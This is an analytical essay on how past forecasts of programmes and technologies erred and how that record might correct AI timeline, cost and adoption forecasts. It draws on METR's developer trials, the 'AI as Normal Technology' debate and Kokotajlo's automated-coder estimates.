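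The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, almost 1.6 times as long as forecast. Outside experts were more optimistic than the developers, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The developers knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the tools date from early 2025. But even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone had forecast.

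METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) called its results unreliable the following February. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates an average speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their forecasts contained some information. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR did not report an 18% boost as a reliable result, though some people have claimed that METR found one.

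In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR says developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The forecasts of early 2025 were clearly too optimistic about the tools of the time. Nobody has yet run a trial that could show the same for the tools of late 2026, and running one may be hard if developers keep refusing to work without AI.

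### Demand ran ahead of the plans

Demand for AI exceeded forecasts, although the measured benefits fell short. The AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost twice what the AI Digest's respondents had expected. Anthropic also planned capacity for far less demand than it got, even though it had strong reasons to forecast accurately, because unused computers are expensive and a shortage turns customers away.

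High demand does not prove that customers gain as much as they think. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI was helping them while it slowed them down, and they might well have paid for it. But AI that saves no time may still be worth paying for if it makes work less tiring or lets people attempt things they would otherwise have skipped.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short can still be useful, since an employee who checks its work may finish sooner than one who starts from nothing. METR was trying to measure how much sooner.

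Demand could also fall short of the plans later. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asks whether there will be enough work for them. Anthropic made its error when computing was scarce. A company that responds by planning for the same growth until 2030 could end up with too much computing capacity.

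## Whether the record of past programmes applies to AI

Correcting an AI forecast using past errors requires choosing which past forecasts to compare it with. A data centre partly resembles a railway, a language model partly resembles a solar panel, and a company's launch date partly resembles the promises about driverless cars. Forecasts for railways and driverless cars were too optimistic, while those for solar panels were too pessimistic, so the choice can determine whether the correction moves the forecast date later or earlier.

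| Case | Who made the forecasts | How far ahead | Direction and rough size of the error | Forecaster's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapon programmes | Programme managers and their superiors | About 13 years | Cost optimistic by 35–46%; median quantity about right | Needed approval and funding |
| Roads, railways and computer projects | Planners and promoters | Until completion | Cost optimistic by 24% for roads and 40% for railways; computer projects on budget at the median, 80% over on average | Usually needed approval |
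| Solar and nuclear power | Energy modellers for solar; utilities and nuclear experts for nuclear | Up to 10 years for solar; varied for nuclear | Solar pessimistic by a factor of almost four; nuclear optimistic by about three | None obvious for solar; often commercial for nuclear |
| Long-range technology forecasts | Futurists, military analysts, companies | Mostly 10–33 years | No lean in one large sample; optimistic for Kahn and Wiener's list and for cultured meat | Reputation, or investors' money |
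| Human-level AI and driverless cars | AI researchers; car and technology companies | 10 to 50 years or more for AI; about 2 to 5 for cars | Early AI dates optimistic, later ones still open; the first driverless taxis took 1.6 times as long as forecast, large fleets far longer | Researchers' faith in their field; companies' products |
| AI benchmark scores | Crowds, superforecasters, AI experts | Mostly 1–3 years | Mostly pessimistic; one maths score came three years early | Small prizes for accuracy |
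| Biological anchors and AI 2027 | Independent researchers | Decades; under 3 years | Growth in effective compute pessimistic (3.6-fold a year against 10.7-fold); AI 2027 optimistic, at 58–90% of its pace | Reputation |
| AI prices, data centres and demand | AI companies, programmers, survey respondents | Mostly under 2 years | First big data centre up to four months late; 2025 revenue almost twice the forecast; early coding tools far less useful than expected | Mixed |

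### What predicts the direction of the error

The forecaster's stake in a programme is the best predictor of whether the forecast is too optimistic. People who needed approval, money or customers were nearly always too optimistic, whether they were planning fighter aircraft, railways, reactors, driverless cars or cultured meat. Selection effects may explain part of this, but the pattern appears in industries that have little else in common.

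A stake in a technology is a good reason to expect a forecaster to be optimistic about it, but forecasters without a stake have erred in both directions. Outsiders underestimated solar power and AI benchmark scores, but superforecasters with nothing to gain from hydrogen or carbon capture were far too optimistic about both. Economists who weren't selling coding tools also expected AI to make METR's programmers much faster.

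Whether a project is physical is much less informative. Solar panels are physical and became cheap faster than forecast, while computer projects have the most extreme overruns in the table. Long-range forecasts about computing came true more often than others, but that doesn't show whether the ones that missed were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The distinction between one-off projects and repeated units fits solar and nuclear power very well, but it fits weapons badly, because factories build missiles by the thousand and the programmes still cost at least a third more than planned. The evidence for the pattern comes mainly from solar and nuclear power.

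Forecasters who had a measured trend but assumed slower progress were too pessimistic in two important cases, solar costs and Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Extending the trend is also unreliable, since it made one forecast of data-centre electricity use much too high and a later one much too low.

Some trends last because people work to keep them going. In their 2026 review of AGI forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues describe how chip makers used Moore's Law as a shared plan for research and investment. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A low cost estimate for a bridge seldom makes the bridge cheaper, but AI companies could sustain the growth of computing by planning around it, as chip makers did.

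Forecasts of wide use look worse than forecasts of a first demonstration, though mostly because of driverless cars. Carbon capture also gives the pattern some support. But solar installations and AI revenue exceeded forecasts, and the median weapon programme bought every unit it had planned.

With eight cases and five possible explanations, a good fit may also be luck. If the direction of each case were predicted by coin toss, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the five explanations got six or more cases right. Several rows also contain errors in both directions, so counting the correct predictions takes judgement. Only the pattern about stakes seems solid enough to use without much further evidence.

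### The argument for expecting delays and overruns

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. New methods, products built on them and people's adoption of those products each move at their own speed. In a talk based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. A language model is a new capability and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals making simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and the larger changes come later.

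Electricity is the usual precedent. According to Sarma's group, productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. But software can reach customers almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from changing how one works. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

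These figures are good evidence against using sign-ups to measure adoption, but they are from 2025 or earlier, and people may have changed their habits since. Revenue is harder to reconcile with the slow-adoption view, because customers paid for far more AI in 2025 than even enthusiasts had forecast. But heavy spending by programmers could produce that result even if most other occupations changed little.

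National statistics do not settle the question. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. These figures could look much the same in the first years of a rapid change. Sarma and colleagues make this point about electricity, which had no measurable effect on productivity for decades but still proved transformative.

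Company incentives are a second reason to expect delays. Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spelled out what that would mean and gave it about a 6% chance.

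Companies also back their forecasts with money, which ought to make them careful. Sarma's group accepts this only in part, because the firms that invest most also make the boldest forecasts, and a firm may invest only to avoid falling behind a rival. Having a stake doesn't always make a company optimistic, since Anthropic's own forecast of demand was much too low. The record from driverless cars and cultured meat still justifies assuming that a company will launch later than it forecasts, but it doesn't justify the same adjustment for forecasters with nothing to sell.

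The third reason is that AI companies need power stations, grid connections and very large buildings, all of which often run late. The first Stargate site was only slightly late, perhaps because it consists of eight similar buildings, but that is one site. Forecasts that depend on new robots or factories resemble those made for past programmes more than forecasts about software do.

### The argument against

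Forecasters without a stake in the outcome have recently underestimated AI, so moving their predicted dates later may make the error worse. However, most of the evidence for this argument comes from overlapping, short-range benchmark forecasts, which weakens it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that they never predicted slow progress in capabilities. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. The benchmark record therefore doesn't count against their essay, but the essay also gives no reason to move forecasts of AI capabilities to later dates.

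Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes AI development year by year, illustrates the difference. The newsletter calls its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says he got the direction of the social effects mostly wrong, and he has conceded this. He is one forecaster, and people remember his story partly because it did well. Even so, applying the same correction to all his predictions would have made the accurate ones worse.

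Sarma and colleagues treat the shift to earlier AGI dates as a strong signal because surveys, forecasting sites and models all show it. They also say that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so their errors may be linked. Costa found that much of the underlying data comes from METR. The agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

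The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which rested on the misread spreadsheet. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and people checked it, as the review discloses.

The rapid growth of AI's inputs is another reason to distrust the older record. Sarma's group reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by between 1,000 and 7,800. No railway programme's main resource ever grew severalfold a year.

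If this growth continues for five years while the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, the largest training run would cost 250 to 1,900 times as much as it does now. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, so a single run would then cost roughly $100 billion to $780 billion. The upper figure is close to everything OpenAI plans to spend on computing through 2030. The argument from inputs is strong for the next few years, but a forecaster who extends the same growth well into the 2030s could easily be too optimistic.

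The most serious objection is that AI can help to improve AI. The older records cover projects such as railways, none of which sped up its own research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains why this matters for adoption. In AI 2027, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback from real use. If AI 2027 is right, hospitals and law firms could take decades to change without delaying the technology.

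Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues add that automating research may only keep progress at its present pace, and that much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from company researchers who have a reason to emphasise it.

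Partial automation also speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up the automated part. Suppose coding is half of all research work and AI makes it 20 times faster. The other half still takes as long as before, so research as a whole goes only 1.9 times faster. That would make any forecast based on the old pace unreliable, but it is much smaller than the sudden jump in some scenarios.

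*AI is not normal technology* objects to comparing AI with past technologies. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI belongs in the same category. The logical point is fair, since a gradual start fits either view. But if every comparison is rejected, there is no record from which to correct forecasts, and so no reason to expect them to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

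### One forecast, several corrections

Adjusting Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder by the record of other forecasts gives a result that depends heavily on which case is used. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 27 months away. The table multiplies those 27 months by the ratio of actual to forecast time in each of four other cases.

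| Past error | Ratio | Corrected wait | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, at 75% of its pace | 1.33 | 36 months | April 2029 |
| Brin's forecast of driverless taxis | 1.6 | 43 months | November 2029 |
| Cotra's growth in effective compute | 0.54 | 15 months | July 2027 |
| Hypermind's forecast for the MATH benchmark | 0.22 | 6 months | October 2026 |

Cotra's ratio follows from her growth rate. If computing grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes 0.54 years to achieve the growth she expected in one year. Forecasters expected the score on MATH to reach about 50% after 46 months, but it took 10 months.

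Adjusting for the error in forecasts of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would also shorten the wait, though the forecasting tournament's probabilities don't give a ratio of actual to expected time. Suppose someone in July 2022 had expected the medal in July 2028. It came in three years instead of six, and the same proportional error would cut 27 months to less than 14.

The MATH correction is almost certainly too large, because Kokotajlo's inputs still gave a date of spring 2028 in August. The other three corrections are harder to dismiss. If the driverless taxis and Cotra's error are given equal weight, the geometric mean of their ratios is 0.93, which gives a wait of 25 months. This hardly moves the central date, but the two cases differ by more than two years, so the forecast should have a wider range.

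The 36-month figure also comes from misapplying the 75% grade, which measures how far reality lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's 2026 median is a different forecast. He applies the 75% pace to the scenario's own schedule, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027, a year before his median. Stretching the 27 months to 36 moves his date later instead.

He had already taken it into account. The April update lists an earlier grade of 65% among his reasons for moving the date earlier. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), reports that he moved his forecast another month earlier because of the 75% grade.

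Counting the same evidence twice can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster first guesses 20 months, but publishes 27 because events moved at 75% of the pace she expected in her last scenario. A reader who knows about that scenario and divides by 0.75 again gets 36 months. That is 1.8 times the first guess, while the evidence supports a factor of 1.33.

Lifland's median already includes a similar correction. In 2025 he chose a later date than his model gave, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He made a smaller allowance of the same kind in August. Adding a standard overrun to his date would partly repeat his own adjustment.

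### Correcting each part separately

One ratio cannot correct a whole AI forecast, because past forecasts of capability, date, cost and quantity have gone wrong in different ways. It is safer to split the forecast into those parts and find out who made it, why, and on what evidence. The next step is to choose a class of past forecasts for each part before calculating how that class changes the answer. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the class that gives the date one wanted.

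| Part of the forecast | Closest past forecasts | Correction they support |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a test score one to three years ahead | Benchmark forecasts by people without a stake | Somewhat higher; no clear correction further ahead |
| Date of a first working system | Company launch dates, or independent technical forecasts | Later for a company's date; a wider range for an independent one |
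| Cost of matching a fixed ability | Past prices on exactly the same measure | Extend the trend, with a wide range |
| Cost of building a site | Finished data centres; large construction projects until there are enough of them | Higher, unless the budget already includes an allowance |
| Quantity in wide use | Driverless fleets and carbon capture, or AI revenue | Lower if users need new equipment or permits; unclear for software |

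The last row doesn't apply to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. A forecast of misuse should therefore start from the date when AI has the capability, with no allowance for slow adoption by businesses.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that AI will do half of all routine legal work by the end of 2028. She gives a 60% chance that a system will be able to do it, a 70% chance that such a system will be cheap enough, and a 60% chance that law firms will then use it that widely. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 25%. She might then raise the first figure to 80% because of the benchmark record and lower the last to 30% because of the evidence on adoption. The overall chance falls to 17%, even though she now thinks it more likely that AI will be able to do the work.
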